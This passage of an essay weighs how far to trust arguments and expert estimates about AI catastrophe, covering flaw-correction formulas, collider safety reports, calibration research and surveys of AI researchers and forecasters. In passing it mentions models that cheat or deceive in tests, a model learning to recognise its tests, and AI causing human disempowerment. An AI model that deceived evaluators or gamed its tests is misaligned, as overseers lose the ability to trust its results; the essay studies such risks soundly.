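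Unlike someone who never thought of the danger, he had come across the idea, but he hadn't examined it and rejected it. He had left it half-formed, as a problem for the distant future, which is close to knowing it only in caricature. Telling him to use his imagination might not have helped, since he had a reason not to examine the idea.

Bengio's story shows that a leading expert can neglect the danger for years, but not how many others are doing so. He also tells it as someone who now thinks he was wrong. A researcher who had moved the other way might say she was once carried away by frightening stories and the company of frightened people. Assuming that today's sceptics have Bengio's old motives would be Bulverism, which means explaining why people are wrong without first showing that they are.

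The charge therefore probably fits some of Field's respondents, who called the risk exaggerated without knowing the argument for it, though we can't tell from the survey how many there were. It also fits Bengio before 2023 fairly well. But LeCun, Narayanan, Kapoor and most of the sceptics who spent 80 hours with their opponents have rival theories of how AI or society works, or think the long chain of events leading to catastrophe is improbable, so the charge doesn't fit them. They may be badly wrong, but to show that, a critic would have to argue about goals, institutions and the speed of progress.

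### Safeguards left out of the model

Concerned experts can also fail to imagine something, such as a safeguard. One sceptic in the forecasting study, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, thought the concerned participants had "a far easier time envisioning futures that lead to extinction" and similar outcomes than benign ones, and that this inflated their estimates.

As a group, the concerned participants also pass the test that the sceptics passed. They could explain why a sceptic expects people to notice dangerous behaviour early and stop it, and why they disagreed. Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts. Inferring from this that they overlook engineering remedies would be as weak as the inference from sceptics' unfamiliarity with instrumental convergence, for much the same reasons.

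But one concerned participant, who had started with a 21% chance of an existential catastrophe, admitted to leaving out regulation and society's other defences: "I did not really include this as part of my original model". By 2023 the participant thought it likely that at least the European Union and the United States would adopt rules that reduced the risk. The omission was a failure of imagination in the strict sense, and correcting it lowered the estimate to 18%.

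## How far to trust one's own argument

A sceptic who has studied the case for an AI catastrophe and rejected it for good reasons can still be wrong, and so can a concerned expert who has studied the objections. Unsound arguments often look sound to the people who make them, so both need to allow for the chance that their own argument has a flaw they haven't noticed.

### A one-in-a-billion estimate

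Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report in which experts calculate that some catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. They think a reader would be naive to adopt that figure. The experts have worked out how likely the catastrophe is *if their argument is sound*, and it may not be. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

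P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The experts' figure is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The fallback figure is P(X|not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Suppose a report by experts puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, and a reader thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. She also thinks that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives one in a million, and the experts' own figure adds almost nothing to that, so her estimate is about a thousand times higher than theirs. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be that the experts had made a mistake.

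Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong matters most when the estimated probability is tiny. An extra 0.001 percentage points doubles an estimate of 0.001% but makes no practical difference to an estimate of 10%. The correction also applies when experts call something impossible, because they have shown only that it is impossible if all their assumptions are right.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if people checked them all as closely as those in the top journals. They treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since a journal retracts a paper only when somebody notices something badly wrong with it.

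### Theory, model and calculation

To judge how likely an argument is to be sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. An astronomer who estimates the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth starts with a theory, such as Newton's account of gravity. She uses it to build a model, which includes the asteroid's position and speed and leaves out whatever she thinks she can ignore, perhaps the pull of the smaller planets. Then she does the calculation. The chance that the whole argument is sound is:

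P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory is adequate for many asteroids even though Einstein improved on it.

Calculations often go wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues therefore think that a one in a thousand chance of error per simple calculation is reasonable for people who estimate risks. They also cite a finding that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong. Most of those errors came from rounding or copying, so they don't show that 11% of the papers' conclusions were wrong.

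The Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how a model can fail. The American scientists who exploded the bomb on 1 March 1954 had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The bomb's designers were leading scientists who understood the relevant physics and knew their work was extremely dangerous, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied much of the energy.

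In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. His estimate was wrong because his theory left out the heat that radioactivity produces inside the Earth. Nobody had discovered radioactivity yet, so checking his arithmetic would not have exposed the error.

Arguments about AI catastrophe usually contain little arithmetic, so the main risk is that the theory or the model is wrong. Take a sceptic who expects a shortage of computing power to prevent an intelligence explosion. She might be 99% sure of her sums and 95% sure that her model is adequate if her theory is. But if she is only 85% sure of her theory of how AI progress depends on computing power, she can be only 80% sure of the whole argument. (These figures are invented.)

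### The collider safety reports

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists replied publicly that high-energy particles from space have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One team used this reasoning to calculate a risk below two in a billion for each year the collider ran, and this calculation became a key part of the safety report.

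The argument in their paper had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the risk they had calculated. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. Any observers would find that their own planet had survived, even in a universe where such disasters were common, because a destroyed planet has no observers. Allowing for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

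The argument had a flaw that its expert reviewers missed, but repairing the flaw didn't reveal a danger. The fallback figure matters because someone who learns that an argument for safety is unsound still has to work out how dangerous the thing is.

The safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) changed more often. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces its history. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate at once, but the next year a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it. CERN then commissioned a new analysis, which appeared in 2008.

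Johnson, a law professor, sees signs that the physicists had decided on the answer in advance. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the reports, later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", but his reason was that the physicists could answer each new speculation with evidence from cosmic rays. People with one strong argument may be right to stay confident when their weaker arguments fail. They may also be replacing each failed argument because they want to run the experiment, and an outsider will struggle to tell which.

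The 2008 analysis was better protected against error because it didn't depend on a single argument. According to the analysis, several different theories imply that black holes would evaporate. If those theories were wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth's long exposure to cosmic rays would show that such black holes are harmless. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

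Ord and colleagues praised the analysis but did not think it should settle the question. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. For illustration, they assumed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. If the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given an unsound argument would then have to be below 0.15%. They wrote that nobody had given a reason to think it was that low, or much idea of what it should be.

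### A sceptic and a concerned expert

The same formula can be applied to AI with made-up figures. A sceptic has an argument which, if it is sound, makes the chance of an AI catastrophe 0.01%. She is 80% sure that it is sound, and without it she would say 5%. Her estimate should be:

0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1%

A concerned expert has an argument which, if it is sound, makes the chance 95%. He is 60% sure of it, and he too would otherwise say 5%:

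0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%

Someone might be only 60% sure of a conclusion because the argument for it needs five claims to be true, and they are about 90% sure of each, given the ones before it. People who find every step of an argument convincing can easily forget how quickly these small doubts lower the probability that the conclusion is true.

Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. They concentrated on arguments for extremely low probabilities, where almost any fallback figure is higher than the original estimate. For extremely high probabilities, doubt lowers the estimate, as it does for the concerned expert. In this example, the two people's estimates differ by a factor of 9,500 at first and by a factor of about 59 once both allow for error, although neither has learned anything new about AI.

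The table shows what happens if they choose other fallback figures.

| Fallback figure | Sceptic's estimate | Concerned expert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 57% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 57% |
| 5% | 1% | 59% |
| 20% | 4% | 65% |

The sceptic's estimate depends almost entirely on the fallback figure, which supplies more than 99% of it when set at 5%. If she improved her argument until it made an AI catastrophe impossible, her estimate would fall only from 1.008% to 1%. She would do better to look for reasons to trust the argument more, since going from 80% to 90% confidence in it would halve her estimate. The concerned expert's estimate depends mainly on how far he trusts his argument. If he were 30% sure of it instead of 60%, his estimate would fall from 59% to 32%.

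Some people's stated estimates already allow for error, and applying the formula to those would count the same doubt twice. A sceptic can check whether hers does by asking what risk she would estimate if her main argument turned out to be wrong. One sceptic in the forecasting study put the risk at one in a billion. For that figure to allow for error already, he would have to think his argument had at most a one in a million chance of being wrong, even if he would then raise his estimate to only one in a thousand.

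### Where a fallback figure could come from

The failure of a sceptic's argument can itself be evidence, so the credence she had before she thought of the argument may be the wrong one to use if it fails. If her argument fails because computing power turns out to be plentiful, an intelligence explosion is more likely than she would have thought before she considered computing power at all. But if it fails because she misread a graph, she may have little reason to worry more.

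She could look at earlier inventions, but from humanity's survival of them she can infer only an upper limit of about 3%. She can't get a figure from total ignorance either.

Suppose a sceptic doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe because she expects a shortage of computing power. She can set that argument aside and estimate how likely a catastrophe would then be. This fallback estimate should draw on her other beliefs, such as an expectation that engineers would notice dangerous behaviour in time. If she has no other reason for doubt, her estimate should be higher than that of someone with several separate reasons.

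She should also consider her opponents' argument, since it may be right if hers is wrong. Suppose she thinks that if her argument fails, there is a 10% chance that the concerned expert's is sound, which would make the risk 95%. If both arguments fail, she would put the risk at 1%. Her estimate if her own argument fails is then about 10%, and her overall estimate is about 2%. So she has reason to study the other side's case carefully even if she is fairly sure of her own.

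The sceptic could also use other people's estimates as her fallback, once she has decided how much weight to give them. None of these methods produces a precise number, so if she reports 1%, she should add that she could defend anything from well below 1% to several per cent. The formula can't show that she ought to be worried. A critic could raise her estimate to 10% by using a fallback of 50%, but he would have to justify the 50%.

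### How often confident people are wrong

Nobody has a record of how often arguments about AI catastrophe turn out to be sound, but researchers have measured how often confident people are right about other things. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed experiments in which people estimated unknown quantities by giving a range they were 98% sure contained the true value. If these people had been well calibrated, the true value would have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it did so between 20% and 50% of the time.

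Later research has found much the same. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the true answer, it does so as little as half the time. The researchers think people know that their knowledge has gaps but don't know how to allow for them when assigning probabilities to the possible answers.

Physicists also underestimate their errors, although stating the uncertainty of a measurement is part of their job. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that they had done so consistently in historical measurements of quantities such as the speed of light. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties missed by more than their 98% ranges allowed, when only 2% should have. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the share ranged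 from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

*Not Normal* (Bailey 2016) extended this work to 41,000 measurements in physics, medicine and other fields. If scientists judged their uncertainties correctly and their errors followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty in fewer than one in a million comparisons. In particle physics and medicine, they differed by that much in about 2% of comparisons.

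Some of the causes would have been hard to foresee. For its first five years, an earlier collider at CERN gave slightly distorted measurements of a particle's mass because electric current was leaking into the machine from nearby railway lines. Bailey writes that nobody had thought of the trains. Agreement between experts doesn't rule out such errors. Between 1935 and 1941, physicists who measured the speed of light agreed on a value 17 kilometres per second below today's.

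Experts have similar trouble with forecasts. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that fewer than half of the outcomes fell within ranges that experts had thought 75% likely to contain them. Laypeople did worse. Most of the experts underestimated infections and deaths, whereas experts had overestimated the severity of the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The experts were overconfident both times, so overconfidence alone is no reason to think an estimate of AI risk is too low.

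NASA's official estimate of the space shuttle's risk was almost certainly too low. Plous reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that the estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but the shuttle *Challenger* exploded on the programme's 25th mission. If the estimate had been right, the chance of a failure within 25 launches would have been one in 4,000. People remember this estimate because it failed so badly, so it tells us little about how often official estimates fail.

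Weather forecasters are an exception. Lichtenstein and colleagues found them quite well calibrated and thought that years of daily practice might explain it. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. Economists wait longer for results. Researchers writing in Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that professional economic forecasters estimated their own uncertainty fairly accurately for periods of up to a year, but not for longer ones.

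A person estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe this century gets no such feedback, so she should probably trust her argument less than she is inclined to. If the sceptic reduces her confidence in her argument from 80% to 60%, her estimate rises from 1% to 2%. If the concerned expert reduces his from 60% to 45%, his estimate falls from 59% to about 46%. But these studies measured confidence about quantities and events, so while they give both people a reason to make some reduction, they don't show how large it should be.

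### Does the method prove too much?

Ord and colleagues argue that the method doesn't rule out everything people do, even though nobody can ever be certain that an argument for safety is sound. A person who drops a pencil, for example, can't completely rule out that this will destroy the world. But no plausible mechanism connects the two, so refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

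Defenders of the Large Hadron Collider made a related objection. One physicist told *The New York Times* that quantum mechanics allowed a minuscule chance that the machine would produce dragons that might eat us. Johnson calls this a straw man. The collider's critics had named a specific process, proposed by physicists themselves, by which the machine could make black holes, rather than relying on the tiny chance that anything at all might happen.

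AI is more like the collider than the pencil, because concerned experts also describe a mechanism. The sceptic needs a reason to reject that mechanism or to think it very unlikely. She can still point out that refusing to build AI has its own risks, such as missing a treatment that would prevent a deadly pandemic. Those risks won't exactly cancel the risks of building it, so she would have to estimate both.

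Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be mistaken, so they apply their method to it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's one-in-a-billion figure at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The overall estimate is then about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the report's figure, so even a reader who is almost sure that they are wrong should make a large correction.

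### Reducing the chance of a flaw

People can greatly reduce the chance of error in an argument, though no amount of checking can eliminate it. Ord and colleagues suggest having others repeat the calculations independently. They also propose splitting an assessment between two teams, one that tries to estimate the risk objectively and one that tries to show that it is real, and having them criticise each other's work over several rounds. If a theory predicts smaller, more frequent accidents as well as the catastrophe, people can check those predictions against what has happened.

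Repeated checks help less when the reviewers think alike. Johnson recounts that one of the Large Hadron Collider's magnet units exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed it too.

A separate argument for the same conclusion gives better protection, as it did for the collider. Suppose the sceptic finds a second argument that also puts the risk at 0.01% if it is sound, and she is again 80% sure that it is. If the two arguments could fail only for unrelated reasons, the chance that both were unsound would be 4%. With the fallback figure still at 5%, her estimate would drop from 1% to about 0.2%. The concerned expert's estimate would rise from 59% to about 81% if he found a second argument as good as his first.

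Neither side should claim the full benefit of having several arguments without checking what those arguments have in common. A sceptic may argue that AI research will be slow to automate and that governments will have time to respond. Both arguments fail if progress is much faster than she expects, so they are more likely to fail together than multiplying their separate chances of failure would suggest.

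## Who the experts on AI risk are and how far they agree

Someone who doubts her own argument about AI catastrophe may want to rely on experts instead, but it is hard to decide who counts as an expert on an event that has never happened. People who build AI systems, people who study their dangers and people with a good forecasting record could all qualify, and their estimates of the risk differ widely.

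### Experts without an answer key

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions about it. By this standard, nobody can yet say who the experts on AI catastrophe are, because nobody knows which views about it are correct. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what other researchers make of it, even if her conclusion is wrong. Many people on both sides of the debate are experts in this sense.

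Goldman suggests five things a layperson can examine when experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their past record.

The arguments often depend on facts that only a specialist can check. A listener may still notice that one expert answers every objection while her rival leaves several unanswered. That suggests she knows more, though a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. This sign favours neither side on AI risk, since each side could state and answer the other's best arguments in the eight-week study that brought sceptics and concerned experts together.

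Credentials don't settle much either. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won their Turing Award for work on neural networks, yet they disagree about whether that work could end in catastrophe. The award was for advances in computer science, which take different skills from predicting how AI will affect the world.

Goldman thinks a past record may be the best evidence that someone is an expert. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know the subject, even if a layperson can't follow how she makes them.

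*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that these methods won't reliably lead laypeople to a better justified judgement. That is probably true for anyone using them to decide whether Hinton or LeCun is right. They are more useful for deciding how much to discount a particular expert's word.

### Regularity and feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out what separates experts who have excellent intuitions from those who only feel as if they do. The two came from opposing schools and expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose hunches were remarkably good.

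They concluded that people develop trustworthy intuitions only when their environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and they get enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in intensive care for newborns, for example, could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Stock traders can't predict share prices this way, because any public sign that a share will rise is already reflected in its price. How confident someone feels is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because unsound ones feel much the same.

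The three groups with a claim to expertise on AI risk all meet these conditions for some questions:

| Group | Regular feedback on | Little or no feedback on |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Whether a training method works | How society will respond to far more capable systems |
| Safety researchers | Whether a model cheats or deceives in a test | Whether such behaviour leads to a catastrophe |
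| Superforecasters | Events within months or a few years | Events decades away |

Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. An AI catastrophe falls in the right-hand column for everybody.

Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true. A safety researcher who retrains a model until it passes her tests could become similarly overconfident if the model has only learned to recognise the tests.

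Superforecasters have a different problem, because years without a disaster barely help to tell a good estimate of a rare disaster from a bad one. One forecaster might put the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 99% if the first is right and 90% if the second is. Ten such years therefore favour the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

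Before he identified superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied long-term political forecasts and found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that nobody can forecast history on this scale. They ask what anyone could have predicted about the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If they are right, a confident 0.1% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe deserves as much suspicion as a confident 90%.

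But they were writing about intuition. The astronomer can predict an eclipse in 2130 because she has a theory that people have tested on thousands of other eclipses. An expert with an equally well-tested theory of advanced AI wouldn't need feedback from actual catastrophes. No one has such a theory yet, so every estimate of the risk depends partly on judgement that nobody has been able to check.

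### What machine-learning researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), whose authors were led by Katja Grace, reports the 2023 round. About 15% of the people invited took part, 2,778 in all, and many of them answered one of three questions about the worst outcomes:

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
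|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers are inconsistent. If people lose control of an advanced AI system and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so the event in the second row can't be more probable than the one in the first. Yet its median was twice as high. Tversky and Kahneman's students made the same mistake about the Californian flood. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine, and a reader should treat these medians as uncertain by at least a factor of two.

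AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues. They received 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate) and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the general question, in the first row above, the median answer was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

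The median doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when a fairly small group changes its answers. The mean is higher than the median in every round because a minority gives very large figures.

It matters more that nine out of ten people didn't reply. In 2023 the organisers limited what the invitation revealed about the questions, so that worried researchers wouldn't be more likely than others to take part. Critics still accused the 2023 survey of overstating the danger, as the title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* does. Grace complained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrated the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

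If worried researchers were twice as likely as the rest to reply to the survey in 2024, the true share giving at least 10% would be about 34%, not 51%, which is still a third of the field. The worried would be a small minority only if the bias were much stronger, and the survey results don't rule that out.

Other answers suggest that some respondents don't act on their own risk estimates. Portfolio reports that 34% wanted AI to progress faster over the next five years, 29% wanted the current pace and 34% wanted it slower. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in six gave a 10% chance or more of the worst outcomes but didn't want AI to slow down. They may think the benefits justify the risk or that AI will also help with safety research, or they may have barely thought about the number they gave.

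Most respondents worried more about ordinary harms. About 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of over 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The two findings are consistent, because a person can think a disaster 5% likely and still worry mostly about harms that are already happening.

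### Specialists and superforecasters

The surveys of AI researchers gathered quick answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants had months to argue and revise. They were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields. These were the median estimates for the rest of the century:

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
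|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| Any cause kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |

On the two questions about AI, "specialists" means specialists in AI. They gave extinction from AI eight times the probability that superforecasters did. For disasters from any cause, the specialists' median was only about twice the superforecasters', so general pessimism among specialists can't explain the whole gap over AI.

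The tournament's 3% and the 10% from AI Impacts are answers to different questions, so they don't show that the tournament's specialists were less worried than other researchers. The 3% is for extinction by 2100. The 10% also covers permanent disempowerment and has no deadline, and either difference should raise the estimate.

In 2025 the Institute also introduced a standing panel of AI experts, which answers new questions every few weeks or months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that questioning the same people repeatedly lets researchers track how individuals change their minds. By contrast, AI Impacts' median may move partly because different people replied.

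In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Bloomberg used the forecasts to answer whether AI will kill us all and concluded, as translated in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, that it probably won't, though the odds remain worryingly high. The Institute's question includes disasters that most people survive and leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die, so the forecasts don't measure the chance of an AI catastrophe. The panel also considered political harms, and in the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

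Readers have already misread one of the panel's results, which the Institute's own report misstated. The Institute had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, and the report presented this as the probability of that scenario. The Institute corrected the wording after a blogger called titotal objected, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two claims are very different, since someone who is certain that 23% of a jury will vote to convict is not predicting a 23% chance of a conviction.

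### Ten per cent of what?

Individual researchers have been giving their own estimates in public, especially since the security incidents of summer 2026. The figure of 10% keeps coming up, attached to different events:

- The median AI researcher in December 2024 gave it to extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time.
- Hinton called it "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.
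- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.
- More than 270 specialists consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave it to AI causing over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody adds safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

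The MIT figure has little to do with extinction, since a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Hinton's estimate is far more alarming than the median researcher's because he gave the same probability for a period of only ten years. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. The 10% figure may be popular mainly because people use it to mean "unlikely, but much too likely".

Others give different numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% for extinction. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Field notes that Yampolskiy says 99%, while LeCun thinks the probability is effectively zero. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of extinction or a comparable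 loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and another group thought nobody knows enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

The experts therefore agree much more about whether the risk deserves attention than about its size. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing. A layperson can report that most experts who give a number give one too large to ignore, but not that experts put the risk at 10%, because serious people have given estimates of 0.4% and 50%, and the surveys offer no reason to think the middle is correct. The agreement that the risk deserves attention isn't unanimous, since LeCun rejects it and some researchers refuse to give a number.

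### The forecasting record

Nobody can score the forecasts of extinction, but many of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and specialists on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups did about equally well.

On AI, both groups expected much less progress than there was. The Institute looked at the probability each group had given to results as good as the ones AI systems achieved by summer 2025:

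| AI result by summer 2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21% | 9% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

The specialists gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results amount to little more than one test, because all four came about through language models improving faster than expected. Multiplying the ratios as if the tests were separate would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, which is far too much.

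Machine-learning researchers underestimated progress too, judging by their own later views. AI Impacts has asked them when machines will have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Forecasters who keep revising in one direction have probably revised too slowly. The answers also depend on wording. When AI Impacts asked in the 2024 survey about automating every occupation, the median answer was 2098.

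This record counts against low estimates of AI risk that depend on slow progress. But a person could have predicted every benchmark result correctly and still be wrong about whether capable systems would turn against people or whether engineers could stop them.

The Institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the near-term questions and their beliefs about long-run risk. A layperson who trusted only the best forecasters in the tournament would still have to choose among very different views on the risk of extinction.

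### People who choose to study the danger

A count of expert opinions can mislead if people's opinions affected whether they became experts. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, about seven in ten specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about one in seven philosophers overall. The specialists may have seen better arguments, but people who already believe in God are also more likely to choose the subject.

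A poll of AI safety researchers will also lean towards high estimates, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary is unlikely to spend a career on it. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed shows how much selection can raise estimates. Its median was about 50% before the discussion, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question. The questions and dates differed a little, but hardly enough to explain a tenfold gap.

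The usual reply is that people also choose to study volcanoes because they find them dangerous, and people still take volcanologists' warnings seriously. This is fair, but volcanologists can check their views against eruptions. When a field has no such check, outsiders have less reason to assume that study has corrected the views its members started with.

Selection lowers some experts' estimates of the risk. People who fear that AI will end the world have a reason not to build it, and some who come to fear it leave, so those who remain in ordinary machine learning will tend to be less worried than if nobody had stayed away or left. This makes AI Impacts' surveys more informative than polls of safety researchers, since the respondents mostly chose AI for other reasons and half of them still put the risk at 10% or more. The surveys may overstate the field's worry, though, if worried people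 were more likely to reply.

Superforecasters earned that title on questions about the next year or two, not for their views on AI. On such questions, it is usually right to predict that things will stay roughly as they are. The habit of predicting little change would bias them towards low estimates of AI risk if AI brings unprecedented changes, but would serve them well if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

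### Shared sources

Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word, however reliable he is, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong.

He shows that the point reaches further than blind obedience. Let *H* be the claim in dispute, and suppose that one expert, *X*, already believes it. A second expert, *Y*, adds evidence only if:

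P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false)

The extra likelihood ratio that *Y* contributes is the probability that she agrees with *X* when *X* is right, divided by the probability that she agrees when *X* is wrong. If *Y* follows *X* only 40% of the time, but equally often whether *X* is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence. *Y* can still be useful after hearing *X*'s reasons if she looks for objections that *X* missed and agrees only when they fail, because she would then catch at least some of *X*'s mistakes.

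Many concerned experts learned the case for an AI catastrophe from the same few books and essays. About 42% of the tournament's specialists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has promoted and funded work on AI risk for years. Experts can also influence each other during a study. The MIT project used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Revising can correct careless mistakes, but some of the final agreement comes from the procedure itself.

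When members of a group rely on the same sources, their views are weaker evidence than they appear, whatever the group believes. Shared sources don't by themselves push estimates up or down. The same objection applies to superforecasters, who learned similar methods, often worked in teams and tend to start from how often similar things have happened before. If that starting point is wrong for AI, it will mislead nearly all of them.

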